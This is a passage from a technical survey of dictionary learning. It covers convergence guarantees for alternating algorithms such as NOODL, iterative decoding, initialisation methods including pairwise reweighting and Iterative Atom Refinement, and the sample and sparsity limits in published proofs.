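### Fresh samples at every step

Theorem 9 assumes new samples at every step. The current dictionary is then independent of the samples used to update it, so the proof can apply Bernstein's inequality as if the dictionary were fixed. This argument fails if the learner reuses samples, because the dictionary then depends on them. Practitioners often make many passes over the same data, so the theorem arguably describes a different procedure from theirs.

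The assumption of fresh samples at each step is not very restrictive for a learner with plenty of data, because the error falls geometrically and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. In the table, the error in the run with limited samples is close to its floor after ten steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, each step uses mk = 400,000 samples, so one could split a data set of four million into ten parts and use each part once. A continuous stream of data satisfies the assumption automatically.

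When data is scarce, the guarantee must hold even when samples are reused. One approach is to prove that the average direction is accurate for every dictionary near A∗ at once, so it doesn't matter how the current dictionary depends on the samples. This is a much stronger statement because all mn entries of the dictionary can vary, and a straightforward proof would need more samples.

*Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning* (2022) proves convergence for an algorithm that uses the same samples at every step. It allows a constant fraction of the entries in each code to be non-zero and needs only order n samples, which is optimal up to a constant factor. But the true dictionary must be orthogonal, so there can be no more atoms than dimensions. The starting point must also be much closer to the true dictionary. The square root of the total squared error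 over all atoms must be of order 1/log n, whereas Arora and colleagues allow each atom an error of that order. With 10,000 atoms, the typical error per atom must therefore be about 100 times smaller. For square dictionaries that are not orthogonal, the paper goes back to processing the data in batches.

For overcomplete dictionaries, *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (Chatterji and Bartlett, 2017) also uses fresh samples at each step but removes the error floor. Its decoder is a convex programme designed to tolerate errors in the dictionary, so the coefficients improve as the dictionary does. If R bounds the largest error in any entry of the dictionary, each step needs order m/(kR²) samples, up to a logarithmic factor, and reduces R by one eighth. Halving R therefore takes about five steps and quadruples the number of samples needed per step.

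Chatterji and Bartlett also replace the condition on the spectral norm with a limit on the size of individual entries, which lets the spectral norm grow with the dimension. But they require k to be at least 2 and at most √n/(2000M²), where M > 1 bounds the size of the coefficients, and this is impossible unless n exceeds 16 million.

Experiments suggest that far fewer samples are enough. Agarwal and colleagues tested an alternating algorithm on random dictionaries. When it started from a perturbed copy of the true dictionary, the number of samples it needed grew only in proportion to the number of atoms. In another experiment, it started from the output of a separate initialisation method, and the error fell at the geometric rate the theory predicts.

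## Recovering coefficient values by iterative decoding

Thresholding can find the right support and still get every value wrong, because finding the support only requires each inner product to be on the correct side of C/2. When the atoms are known exactly, the error in a coefficient is the cross-talk at its atom. For 100 active coefficients of ±1 in the random dictionary with n = 10,000, the typical error is 10% in each value. More samples do not reduce this error, because each sample has its own code and cross-talk.

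Suppose two atoms a and b have an inner product of 0.3 and the true code is (1, 1). The sample a + b has an inner product of 1.3 with each atom, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps both atoms, but their estimated coefficients are 30% too high. The reconstruction 1.3a + 1.3b therefore overshoots the sample, and the decoder can use the difference to correct the coefficients.

### Iterative hard thresholding

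Rambhatla and colleagues repeat this correction many times. Their algorithm, NOODL, starts from the same thresholded inner products as the method of Arora and colleagues and then applies

x ← threshold_τ(x − η_xAᵀ(Ax − y)),

where η_x is a step size and τ a new threshold. This is iterative hard thresholding. The expression inside the threshold is a gradient step on half the squared reconstruction error, with the dictionary fixed.

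In the example, Ax − y is 0.3a + 0.3b, which has an inner product of 0.39 with each atom. A step of 0.5 lowers each coefficient by 0.195, from 1.3 to 1.105. The error falls from 0.3 to 0.105, and each further step again multiplies it by 0.35. For the code (1, −1), the first pass gives 0.7 and −0.7, and each step multiplies the error by 0.65:

| Steps | Error for code (1, 1) | Error for code (1, −1) |
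|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.000008 | 0.004 |

The second code converges more slowly because a and −b partly cancel, so the same error in the coefficients changes the reconstruction less.

The threshold τ can be much lower than C/2. For example, an inactive atom c that overlaps a and b by 0.2 each has an inner product of 0.4 with the sample, and the first threshold removes it. In the next step its inner product with the overshoot is only 0.12, so the update would give it a coefficient of −0.06. One step later, the coefficient would be −0.021.

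A low threshold also lets the decoder repair some mistakes. Rambhatla and colleagues set η_x = 0.2 and τ = 0.1 in their experiments. If all the other coefficients are right, an atom that the first pass missed gains a fifth of its true coefficient in one step, so it is added if that coefficient is at least 0.5 in magnitude. The coefficient of an atom included by mistake shrinks by a fifth at each step until it falls below 0.1 in magnitude and the atom is removed. The convergence proof doesn't rely on these repairs, because it requires the first pass to find the right signed support and the later steps to preserve it.

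### The limit for a fixed support

Once the support S stops changing, the threshold has no effect on the active coefficients, and the iteration is

x_S ← x_S − η_xA_Sᵀ(A_Sx_S − y).

It comes to rest at the code x̂_S for which A_SᵀA_Sx̂_S = A_Sᵀy. These are the equations for least squares on the active atoms. Let G = A_SᵀA_S again be the matrix of their inner products. Subtracting x̂_S from both sides of the iteration shows that

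x_S − x̂_S ← (I − η_xG)(x_S − x̂_S).

By Gershgorin's theorem, the eigenvalues of G differ from 1 by at most (k − 1) times the coherence of the estimated dictionary. If this product is below 1 and η_x is not too large, the distance to x̂_S shrinks geometrically. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.3 and 0.7, which give the factors 0.35 and 0.65.

Substituting y = A∗_Sx∗_S gives the error that remains:

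x̂_S − x∗_S = G⁻¹A_Sᵀ(A∗_S − A_S)x∗_S.

It depends only on the errors in the active atoms. The cross-talk between exact atoms, which the first pass could not remove, has disappeared.

Rambhatla and colleagues follow each coefficient separately, so that they can also check that it stays above the threshold. If δ_j is the error in atom j, an active coefficient changes according to

x_j ← (1 − η_x)x_j + η_x(1 − δ_j²/2)x∗_j + η_xξ_j,

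where

ξ_j = Σ_{i≠j} ⟨A_j, A∗_i − A_i⟩x∗_i + Σ_{i≠j} ⟨A_j, A_i⟩(x∗_i − x_i).

The first sum comes from the dictionary error and stays the same throughout decoding. The second comes from the errors in the other coefficients and shrinks with them. (The paper splits the first sum into three terms and bounds each separately. The three add up to the single term given here, so the variance bound of 9kδ² could be kδ².)

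To preserve the support, the proof sets τ to η_x times a bound on ξ_j. This bound includes the total error in the coefficients, which is unknown in practice, so one chooses constants instead.

### The convergence theorem

After decoding a batch of samples, NOODL updates the dictionary with the sign rule of Arora and colleagues and rescales every atom to unit length. The main theorem makes six assumptions:

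- A.1: The incoherence parameter μ is at most of order log n, the spectral norm of A∗ is of order √(m/n), and m is at most a constant multiple of n.
- A.2: The codes follow the model of Arora and colleagues, including the minimum magnitude C.
- A.3: The sparsity k is at most of order √n/(μ log n).
- A.4: The starting dictionary is (δ, 2)-near to A∗, with δ at most a small multiple of 1/log n.
- A.5: The step size for the dictionary is of order m/k.
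- A.6: The decoding step η_x is below 1, and both η_x and τ suit the values of k, n, μ and the current dictionary error.

Each dictionary step uses order mk² fresh samples, up to logarithmic factors, and order log n decoding iterations per sample. With probability at least one minus a small constant at each step, the codes have the right signed support, and after t steps

‖Aᵗ_i − A∗_i‖² ≤ (1 − ω)ᵗ‖A⁰_i − A∗_i‖²

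(x_i − x∗_i)² ≤ O(k(1 − ω)^(t/2)‖A⁰_i − A∗_i‖) for every active atom i,

where ω is between 0 and 1/2. Neither bound has a floor. "Exact recovery" here means that both errors can become as small as one likes, with a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

The printed proof needs two repairs. The first is to the bound on the part of ξ_j that comes from the dictionary error. This part is typically at most δ√k, but the proof uses a bound of order √(kδ) so that the probability of exceeding it vanishes as δ shrinks. The proof then uses this looser bound to estimate the sampling error of the dictionary update. With the stated number of samples, the estimate is of order √(δ/k), which is small compared with δ only while δ is well above 1/k. The argument therefore cannot show that the dictionary converges to A∗. Replacing √(kδ) with δ√k, up to logarithmic factors,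 fixes this.

The other repair concerns the starting point. The proof assumes that k times the coherence of the estimated dictionary is less than 1. But atom errors of δ can raise the coherence by 2δ, so this requires δ < 1/(2k), which A.4 does not ensure when k is much larger than log n. The problem is real for some errors. Take 100 orthonormal atoms and remove from each its component along their sum. Each atom turns by only 5.7 degrees, but the 100 estimates now add up to zero, so least squares on them has no unique solution. Errors in random directions would not cause this.

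One could avoid the problem by first running the simpler algorithm of Arora and colleagues. With enough samples, its error falls to order k/n, which is below 1/(2k) when k is less than a constant times √n.

### How accurate codes remove the systematic error

In the previous section, two exactly known atoms with an overlap of 0.01 drifted apart because the residuals for a + b and a − b did not cancel. With iterative decoding, the codes converge to (1, 1) and (1, −1), so both residuals vanish and the atoms stay in place.

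The same holds in general if the support is right and decoding has reached its limit. The reconstruction is then the projection P_Sy of the sample onto the span of the active estimates. Averaging the sign rule over the coefficients, as in Lemma 11 of Arora and colleagues, leaves −p_i(I − P_S)A∗_i for each support that contains atom i. The estimate A_i lies in the span, so (I − P_S)A_i = 0 and the average direction is

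g_i = p_iq_i × average of (I − P_S)(A_i − A∗_i) over supports containing i.

This is zero when A_i = A∗_i, even if every other atom is still wrong. When A_i is not exact, the update removes the part of its error outside the span of the active estimates. In high dimensions, that part is nearly all of a typical error.

Rambhatla and colleagues must account for a finite number of decoding steps, but they also arrive at the correlation condition from the previous section with ε = 0. Their bound on the interference from other coefficients holds only if k is at most of order √n.

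The projection formula also suggests that order mk² samples per step is far more than necessary. The residual is never longer than (A∗_S − A_S)x∗_S, whose mean squared length is at most kδ². An atom is active in about pk/m of the p samples, so averaging leaves a sampling error of about

√(kδ² / (pk/m)) = δ√(m/p).

The sparsity k cancels, so a moderate multiple of m samples should be enough. This estimate ignores logarithmic factors and samples with wrong supports. For m = 20,000 and k = 20, the theorem's sample size of order mk² is eight million per step if the constant is one.

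### Experiments on synthetic data

Rambhatla and colleagues compared NOODL with online dictionary learning and both versions of the Arora algorithm. They used n = 1,000, m = 1,500 and p = 5,000 samples per step, with sparsity levels k = 10, 20, 50 and 100. NOODL converged geometrically at all four levels, and they stopped it when the dictionary error fell below 10⁻¹⁰. For k up to 50, both versions of the Arora algorithm stalled at a substantial error. Online dictionary learning converged much more slowly than NOODL.

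The projection method, one of the older versions, probably stalled because of the sampling error described in the previous section. NOODL avoids this because its residuals shrink along with the dictionary error.

The experiments used settings well outside the range the theorem covers. With a constant of one, A.3 limits k to less than eight for any dictionary of this size. The theorem requires on the order of mk² samples per step, and mk² is 15 million at k = 100. The experiment used 5,000 samples per step, or 3.3 per atom. NOODL also converged from starting points outside the region in A.4, reaching the geometric rate once it came close enough.

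Another experiment used n = 100 and k = 3, varied the dictionary size and the number of samples, and averaged the results over ten simulations. The starting atoms were off by 2/log n, or about 25 degrees. A trial counted as a success if the relative error fell below 5 × 10⁻⁷ within 50 steps. The success rate rose sharply at p/m = 1 for the dictionary and at p/m = 0.75 for the coefficients. The coefficients may have needed fewer samples because a few slowly converging atoms always add to the dictionary error but affect only the samples that contain them.

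These results confirm that the number of samples grows in proportion to m, but they don't test the factor k² because k was fixed at 3. The larger experiment is better evidence about k², since 5,000 samples were enough for every k from 10 to 100.

### Alternating between convex decoding and least squares

An earlier algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues also drives both errors to zero, but it needs more computation per step. In each round t, it decodes every sample by minimising ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖y − Ax‖ ≤ ε_t, where ε_t bounds the current dictionary error. It then sets entries below 9kε_t to zero, refits the whole dictionary to the codes by least squares and rescales the atoms.

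The refitted dictionary differs from A∗ by A∗(X∗ − X)X⁺, where the columns of X∗ and X are the true and estimated codes and X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X. The diagonal entries of (X∗ − X)X⁺ only change the length of each atom, which the rescaling corrects. The off-diagonal entries mix other atoms into each one, and most of the proof consists of bounding these entries. If the starting dictionary is within 1/(2592k²) of A∗ and k is at most of order n^(1/6), the iteration converges linearly, with the error at least halving in each round.

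The theorem has some advantages over the one for NOODL. It requires restricted isometry instead of low coherence, and it does not require non-zero coefficients to have a minimum magnitude C. The thresholded support only has to be a subset of the true support, and because the threshold falls with the dictionary error, every non-zero coefficient eventually passes it. The listed assumptions also do not require the coefficients to have mean zero.

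The algorithm can also reuse the same samples in every round, because the proof bounds the off-diagonal entries for all sufficiently small coefficient errors at once. It needs order m² samples in total, up to a logarithmic factor.

Agarwal and colleagues bounded every coefficient error by 9kε_t, which goes to zero, before Rambhatla and colleagues described their theorem for NOODL as the first on exact recovery of the coefficients. NOODL's errors also go to zero, and it improves on the earlier result by recovering the complete signed support at every step, permitting a much larger k and decoding with less computation.

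The constants in the older theorem are also prohibitive. For k = 5, each starting atom must be within about 0.0009 degrees of the truth. The proven contraction factor is at least 25,050k³/√n, so even for k = 1 the theorem guarantees that the error halves only if n exceeds 2.5 billion. In practice the method works from much further away. With n = 100, m = 200 and k = 3, Agarwal and colleagues reduced the error from 0.56, about 13,000 times the permitted distance, to 10⁻⁶. For speed, they replaced the convex programme in this experiment with a gradient method that keeps the codes sparse, so the algorithm they tested is closer to NOODL.

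### Decoders unrolled into networks

A neural network can carry out a fixed number of decoding iterations as its successive layers. This unrolled decoder can be trained by backpropagation, which accounts for how a change in the dictionary alters the codes. Tolooshams and Ba (2021), in *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, analyse an unrolled decoder that uses soft thresholding, which sets small entries to zero as before but also moves every other entry towards zero by the threshold. With a fixed penalty λ, the layers converge to the lasso solution.

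This shrinkage causes an error that more layers cannot remove. In the example with a and b, a penalty of 0.25 gives coefficients of 0.81 for the code (1, 1) and ±0.64 for (1, −1), even though the dictionary is exact. The shrinkage also brings back a systematic error in the dictionary. If both codes are equally common, the ordinary gradient update moves a slightly away from b, because the two residuals no longer cancel.

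Tolooshams and Ba prove, under assumptions close to NOODL's, that the first layer finds the right signed support and that later layers preserve it. If the penalty decreases from layer to layer as the codes improve, the coefficient error falls to order √(kδ), as in NOODL's theorem. With a fixed penalty, an additional error of order λ remains.

They also compare ways of updating the dictionary. With a fixed penalty, backpropagating the reconstruction error through all the layers leads closer to A∗ than holding the codes fixed. With a decaying penalty, the bias in the dictionary vanishes. These results describe average directions with unlimited samples, so they do not replace NOODL's sample count. The unrolled network outperformed NOODL's decoder in an image denoising test, but that test cannot check recovery because photographs have no true dictionary.

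Backpropagation through many layers can be unstable. Tolooshams and Ba report that Malézieux, Moreau and Kowalski (2022) traced this to inaccurate codes in the early layers. Malézieux et al. studied how well the layers approximate the lasso solution for the current dictionary, not how well they recover the true code. Tolooshams and Ba show that the instability disappears if the first layer finds the right support. If it does not, they recommend leaving the penalty out of the training loss.

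Some more recent work on unrolled decoders does not aim at recovery. In *Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders*, Lin, Yan and Tran (2025) train decoders together with a dictionary and an image classifier. For the version with a convex decoder, they argue that the alternating updates converge to a critical point of the training objective, where its slope is zero. Such a point can be far from the true dictionary and codes, and the proof does not assume that true ones exist.

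### Exact recovery with noise

If a sample contains Gaussian noise w with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, even a decoder that knows the true dictionary and support cannot recover the coefficient values exactly. Least squares has an error of G⁻¹A_Sᵀw. For two atoms with an inner product of 0.3, the standard deviation of this error is about 1.05σ per coefficient. More iterations do not reduce it, and neither do more samples, because each sample has its own noise.

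The errors in the dictionary do average out, because with the right supports the noise is independent of the signs in the update and adds no bias. In the earlier example with m = 20,000, k = 20 and σ = 0.01, the noise in a sample has length about 1. With 400,000 samples, each atom is active in about 400 of them, so a full-length update leaves an error of about 1/√400 = 0.05 in each atom. With the ten million samples required by Nguyen and colleagues' analysis, the error would be about 0.01.

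With noise, therefore, the dictionary error can still approach zero as the number of samples grows, but the coefficient errors level off at roughly σ. The signed support can remain exactly right in nearly all samples if the smallest coefficients are well above the noise level. Rambhatla and colleagues remark that NOODL tolerates independent noise of limited variance, but they prove the theorem only for noiseless samples and leave a precise analysis of noise to future work.

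## Finding a starting dictionary

The convergence theorems for alternating algorithms assume a starting dictionary close to the true one. Arora and colleagues allow each atom an error of at most a small multiple of 1/log n, so that thresholding finds the right signed supports from the first step.

For n = 10,000, 1/log n is 0.109, and unit vectors that far apart form an angle of about six degrees. A random unit vector is typically almost perpendicular to any given atom, with an inner product of only about 0.01 and a distance of about √2. Even the nearest of 20,000 atoms is typically more than 87 degrees away. The probability that a random vector is within six degrees of any of them is below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰.

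The thresholding algorithm makes no progress from a random starting dictionary. If k = 20 and the coefficients are ±1, a sample's inner product with a random unit vector is typically about 0.045, and practically no inner products reach the threshold of 0.5. Every code is zero, so the update leaves the dictionary unchanged.

A sample is a slightly better guess than a random vector because it contains k atoms. Rescaled to unit length, it has an inner product of about 1/√k = 0.22 with each of them, so it is still 77 degrees away from each. Arora and colleagues note that practitioners usually start from random vectors or samples and that this often works, but did not know how to analyse either choice.

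### Clustering correlated samples

Two samples that share an atom tend to have an inner product with a large absolute value. In the random dictionary with 20,000 atoms in 10,000 dimensions, a shared atom with coefficients of ±1 contributes +1 or −1. The other pairs of atoms contribute cross-talk with a standard deviation of about k/√n. For k = 10 this is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 almost perfectly separates pairs of samples that share an atom from pairs that don't. For k = 20 it is 0.2, and about 1.2% of pairs with no common atom pass the threshold, while only 2% of all pairs share an atom. This kind of test therefore works only when k is well below √n.

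Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New algorithms for learning incoherent and overcomplete dictionaries*, use the test to build a graph. Each sample is a node, and an edge joins each pair of samples with a large inner product. The samples that contain a given atom form a densely connected cluster. But each sample contains k atoms and so belongs to k clusters, so methods that assign each item to only one cluster don't work.

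One can isolate a cluster by taking two connected samples u and v and collecting the samples connected to both. Suppose u and v share only atom i. A fraction k/m of all samples contain atom i and are therefore connected to both. Another fraction, about (k²/m)², are connected to both by coincidence, because they share one atom with u and a different one with v. With k = 10 and m = 20,000, the two fractions are 0.05% and 0.0025%, so about 95% of the collected samples contain atom i. Their top singular vector, the direction along which they vary most, is a good estimate of the atom.

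Using groups of ℓ connected samples instead of pairs reduces the coincidental fraction to (k²/m)^ℓ, but there are many more groups to search. Arora and colleagues report that the method of Arora, Ge and Moitra works for k up to n^(1/2−γ)/μ for any γ > 0, with a running time of n^Θ(1/γ), so the exponent grows without limit as k approaches √n.

Agarwal and colleagues also use a clustering step to find the starting dictionary for their alternating algorithm. Their guarantees allow k up to order n^(1/4)/μ or n^(1/6)/μ, depending on the assumptions. According to *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, the clustering step assumes that non-zero coefficients are bounded away from zero. The complete procedure therefore needs a minimum magnitude C, even though the alternating algorithm alone does not.

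Both clustering approaches need at least order m² samples, which is 400 million for 20,000 atoms.

### Pairwise reweighting

Arora and colleagues replace the graph with a weighted average. They pick two samples u and v, give each fresh sample y the weight ⟨u, y⟩⟨v, y⟩, and compute

M = E[⟨u, y⟩⟨v, y⟩ yyᵀ].

If u and v share atom i, a fresh sample that contains atom i has a large inner product with both. Flipping the sign of the atom's coefficient flips both inner products, so their product, the sample's weight, stays the same, and the contributions of these samples add up. A sample that shares an atom only with u gets a weight of random sign, because its inner product with v is only cross-talk.

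To make this precise, let U and V be the supports of u and v, and let β_i = ⟨A∗_i, u⟩ and β′_i = ⟨A∗_i, v⟩. Each β_i is the coefficient of atom i in u plus cross-talk. Let q_i be the probability that atom i is active, q_ij the probability that atoms i and j both are, and c_i the mean fourth power of an active coefficient. Expanding the expectation gives

M = Σ_{i∈U∩V} q_ic_iβ_iβ′_i A∗_iA∗_iᵀ + E₁ + E₂ + E₃.

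The main term contains only the shared atoms. With a single shared atom, its top singular vector is that atom. The error terms are:

- E₁ is the same sum over the atoms that u and v do not share. At least one of β_i and β′_i is then pure cross-talk.
- E₂ = Σ_{i≠j} q_ijβ_iβ′_i A∗_jA∗_jᵀ. Atom i produces the weight, and atom j happens to be in the same sample.
- E₃ = Σ_{i≠j} q_ij(β_iβ′_j + β′_iβ_j)A∗_iA∗_jᵀ. Here u responds to one atom in the sample and v to another.

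All other terms average to zero if any four active coefficients are independent. Pairwise independence, which is all the model assumes, is not enough.

The main term is of order k/m when u and v share one atom. If m is of order n, E₂ and E₃ have spectral norms of order k³/n², which is smaller than the main term by a factor of order k²/n. The printed bound on E₁ is derived as if β_i and β′_i were both cross-talk, which leaves out atoms that appear in only one of the two samples. For those atoms, one factor can be of order log m, while the other is at most of order μk log m/√n. So E₁ is at most of order (k/m) × μk log² m/√n, which is still small enough under the theorem's assumption on μ.

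Together the errors are at most a small multiple of k/(m log n). Wedin's theorem bounds how far a perturbation can turn a singular vector, based on the perturbation's size relative to the gap between singular values. It implies that the top singular vector of M is within a small multiple of 1/log n of the shared atom, up to sign, which is close enough for the alternating algorithm.

In the dictionary of spikes and Hadamard atoms, with n = 10,000, k = 20 and coefficients of ±1, the main term is about 0.001. E₃ causes most of the top singular vector's rotation, but tilts it by only about 1.3 degrees.

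The learner doesn't know which pairs share exactly one atom, but it can tell from the singular values of M. If u and v share no atom, only the errors remain and the top singular value is small. If they share two or more, the second singular value is also of order k/m. The algorithm therefore keeps the top singular vector only if the first singular value is large and the second is small. It discards a vector that is within 1/log m of one already on its list, since true atoms are much further apart than that. The learner can find the atoms this way without knowing how many there are. A final projection onto a convex set bounds the spectral norm of the list.

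### What pairwise reweighting costs

The algorithm draws u and v from a first set of order m samples and estimates M from a second set of order mk samples, where both sizes are up to logarithmic factors. It can reuse the second set for every pair because the proof only requires each u and v to be independent of the samples they weight.

The logarithmic factors matter in the example with k = 20. Of p fresh samples, about pk/m contain the shared atom, and each of those samples also contributes 19 other atoms with random signs. The average therefore has a sampling error of about √(m/p) relative to the main term. With p = mk = 400,000, the error is 0.22, or roughly 13 degrees. Reducing the error to 1/log n takes about 1.7 million samples.

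The search takes at least as much computation as 700 updates of the whole dictionary. Only about 2% of random pairs share exactly one atom, and the algorithm has to try about 15 million pairs to find all 20,000 atoms with 99% probability. Computing the top singular vector for one pair takes at least np operations, while one update of the whole dictionary takes order mnp.

The sparsity limit is also lower for pairwise reweighting. Arora and colleagues announce results for k up to order √n/(μ log n), but their detailed theorem requires k to be at most a small multiple of √n/(μ log³ n). With μ = 1 and a constant of one, this limit is below one at n = 10,000 and reaches two only at about n = 200 million. The calculation for spikes and Hadamard atoms suggests that the method works at far smaller sizes than the proof covers.

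### How close a start has to be

These initialisation methods aim for the distances that existing convergence proofs require, and later proofs allow larger distances. Agarwal and colleagues needed each atom to be within order 1/k² of the truth. In *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning*, Schnass (2015) analysed algorithms that alternate between thresholding and averaging. Up to a logarithmic factor, their convergence radius is inversely proportional to the ratio between the largest and smallest non-zero coefficients. The earlier example of a tilted atom showed the same dependence.

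*Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* proves that the method of optimal directions and online dictionary learning converge from two kinds of starting dictionary. The first is within order γ/log m of the true dictionary, where γ is the smallest possible coefficient divided by the largest. The second can be much further away, with atoms at nearly the maximum distance of √2, if each estimated atom can be clearly matched to a different true atom. Every inner product between matched atoms must be larger, by a factor of order log m, than the largest inner product between an estimated atom and a true atom it isn't matched to. The starting dictionary must also be incoherent and have a moderate spectral norm.

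A starting dictionary can work even when it is far from the true one. Suppose every estimated atom is 60 degrees from its true atom, in a random direction, with n = 10,000, k = 20 and coefficients of ±1. The inner products with the sample are then about 0.5 in size for active atoms and about 0.045 for inactive ones. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss about half of the active atoms, but the decoder in this analysis keeps the k inner products that are largest in size, which gives the right support. The average update then moves every estimate almost directly onto its true atom, so a single step can bring the dictionary within the smaller radius.

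The constants are again restrictive. For 20,000 equally frequent atoms, k = 20, coefficients of ±1 and a target accuracy of 0.0001, the largest constants the proof allows give a radius of 0.0006, or 0.03 degrees. They also require a coherence below about 0.00014, but the Welch bound, a lower bound on coherence, is 0.007 for a dictionary of this size.

A random dictionary rarely meets the condition for a distant start, because each estimated atom overlaps about equally with thousands of true ones. Ruetz and Schnass (2023) expect that, after relabelling, a large part of a random dictionary will still meet the condition and that those atoms will converge, but they leave the proof to future work.

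### A withdrawn claim about random starts

In 2017, Chatterji and Bartlett claimed in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning with random initialization* that alternating minimization provably converges to the global optimum from a random start, with the dictionary error measured by its largest entry. They withdrew the claim after Shivam Garg pointed out an error, added an assumption about the starting dictionary, and changed the title to refer only to local convergence.

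The error of a random start looks small in very high dimensions if it is measured by its largest entry. A unit vector whose length is spread evenly over n coordinates has entries of about 1/√n, so any two such vectors nearly agree in every coordinate even if they are perpendicular. At n = 10,000, the largest entrywise difference between two random dictionaries with 20,000 atoms is still about 0.08. The theorem requires more than 16 million dimensions, so the result would have applied only to enormous problems anyway.

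But a learner cannot use this kind of closeness to find the true dictionary, because a random start is about as close to any relabelled copy of it. A proof that the algorithm converges to whichever true dictionary lies within that distance would apply to all of these copies, but the algorithm can converge to only one.

### Starts that fail

Some starting dictionaries lead to the wrong answer, no matter how many samples the learner has. Ruetz and Schnass remark in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* that one can construct incoherent starting dictionaries from which both of their algorithms converge to a local minimum that is not equivalent to the true dictionary.

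A small example shows what goes wrong. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be orthonormal atoms, let w be a unit vector perpendicular to all three, and let every sample be one atom with coefficient ±1. The decoder keeps the largest inner product. Start with

d₁ = 0.8a₁ + 0.6w, d₂ = 0.6a₁ − 0.8w, d₃ = (a₂ + a₃)/√2.

The algorithm recovers only one atom from these three estimates, even though they are orthonormal. It always selects d₁ for samples containing a₁, so d₁ moves to a₁. It never selects d₂. For samples containing a₂ or a₃, it selects d₃. Samples with a₂ pull d₃ towards a₂ as hard as those with a₃ pull it towards a₃, so it stays halfway between them.

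Practitioners often replace unused atoms during training, which would fix the problem in this example. Ruetz and Schnass hope that a theorem on partial convergence would give such replacement strategies a firmer basis.

### Iterative Atom Refinement

If repeated runs are cheap, the learner does not need a good start for the whole dictionary at once. Christie, Moscoso and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Atom Refinement*, look for one atom at a time. Their algorithm begins with a random unit vector d and repeats two steps:

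1. Select the p/m samples with the largest inner products ⟨d, y⟩.
2. Replace d with the average of the selected samples, rescaled to unit length.

They prove that, with high probability, d isolates a true atom after three updates. The proof makes strong assumptions. The atoms are orthonormal, so there are at most n of them, and every code has exactly k entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The data contain each possible support exactly once. The number of atoms must also be large while k stays fixed.

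The proof tracks f_i, the fraction of selected samples that contain atom i. The average of the selected samples is Σ f_ia_i, so after an update the inner product of d with a_i is proportional to f_i. The learner cannot observe these fractions, but they determine the next update.

Suppose that d has a larger inner product with a₁ than with a₂. If a selected sample contains a₂ but not a₁, replacing a₂ with a₁ gives another sample in the data, because every support is present. The new sample has a larger inner product with d, so the algorithm selects it too. Different original samples give different new ones, so at least as many selected samples contain a₁ as contain a₂, and f₁ ≥ f₂. The same argument applies to every pair of atoms, so an update never reverses their order. Christie and colleagues call this the monotonicity principle.

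An unchanged order is not enough for convergence, because the leading atom might stay only slightly ahead. The proof shows that its lead grows:

- The first update creates a gap. In the limit of many atoms, f₂/f₁ is distributed like a uniform random number between 0 and 1 raised to the power 1/(√k + 1). For k = 3, the median ratio is 0.78. All but a fixed number of atoms appear much less often than a₁.
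- At the second update, far more samples contain a₁ than the algorithm can select. A sample without a₁ can compete only if it contains at least two of the few other leading atoms. Such samples make up a fraction of order 1/m of the selection, so f₁ is at least 1 − O(1/m).
- By the third update, d is so close to a₁ that every sample containing a₁ has an inner product near 1 and all others are near 0. All the selected samples therefore contain a₁.

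The vector d does not become equal to a₁, because the selected samples also contain other atoms, whose nonnegative coefficients cannot cancel. With 300 atoms and k = 3, Christie and colleagues found that the inner product of d with its atom levelled off at 0.988, an angle of nine degrees. But d is close enough to identify every sample that contains a₁, which gives the complete row of coefficients for that atom. Once the learner has all m rows, least squares recovers the dictionary exactly.

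### How many runs it takes

By symmetry, each run finds a uniformly random atom, so the number of runs follows from the coupon collector's problem. The probability that R independent runs all miss a given atom is (1 − 1/m)^R, which is at most exp(−R/m). By the union bound, the runs find all m atoms with probability at least 1 − ε if

R ≥ m(log m + log(1/ε)).

For 1,000 atoms and 99% confidence, R = 1,000 × (6.908 + 4.605) ≈ 11,513.

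This calculation assumes every run succeeds, but the convergence theorem guarantees success only with high probability. If 5% of runs failed and the learner could detect and discard them, the number would rise to about 12,100. An undetected failure would add a false atom to the dictionary.

Requiring every possible support is much harder to satisfy. With 1,000 atoms, there are about 166 million supports for k = 3 and eight trillion for k = 5. Requiring orthonormal atoms is less rigid, since a linear change of coordinates can make any linearly independent atoms orthonormal, although no such change exists for an overcomplete dictionary.

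### Experiments outside the theorem

Christie and colleagues also tested the algorithm where the theorem does not apply. With 500 orthonormal atoms, k = 3 and a random 1% of the possible samples, 3,235 runs covered every atom, close to the m log m = 3,107 expected from the coupon collector's problem. They counted an atom as covered if it was the nearest atom to some run's final vector, however far away that vector was. Unrefined random unit vectors would cover an orthonormal dictionary at the same rate, so the count shows only that the runs spread evenly over the atoms.

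Other experiments are more informative. For random Gaussian dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, single runs converged in five or six iterations, whether the coefficients all equalled 1 or varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Christie and colleagues also report recovering all 300 atoms in as few as 30 dimensions, where the coherence reached 0.70. This took about twice as many runs as expected from the coupon collector's problem.

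One experiment compared several methods on 25,000 samples from 500 orthonormal atoms with k = 5. From a random start, the standard method of optimal directions failed completely when it ran its sparse decoder to convergence before each dictionary update. With a single decoding step per update, the same method found 85% to 95% of the atoms, and five random starts followed by clustering recovered every atom almost perfectly. Precise decoding with a wrong dictionary may therefore hinder recovery, although no theorem yet explains this for the full alternating method.

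On the same data, Iterative Atom Refinement found all 500 atoms and ran more than ten times faster, but its estimates had inner products of only about 0.965 with the true atoms, an angle of about 15 degrees. Arora and colleagues guarantee convergence from estimates within a constant times 1/log n of the true atoms. For n = 500, even a constant of one would allow only about nine degrees, so at this sample size the algorithm's output would fall outside the guaranteed range.

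## Identifiability and the limits on sparsity and samples

A learner without a trustworthy starting dictionary often runs its algorithm several times and keeps the result with the lowest value of some objective. For noiseless samples, a common objective is the average size of the codes:

L(A) = average over samples of the smallest ‖x‖₁ such that Ax = y.

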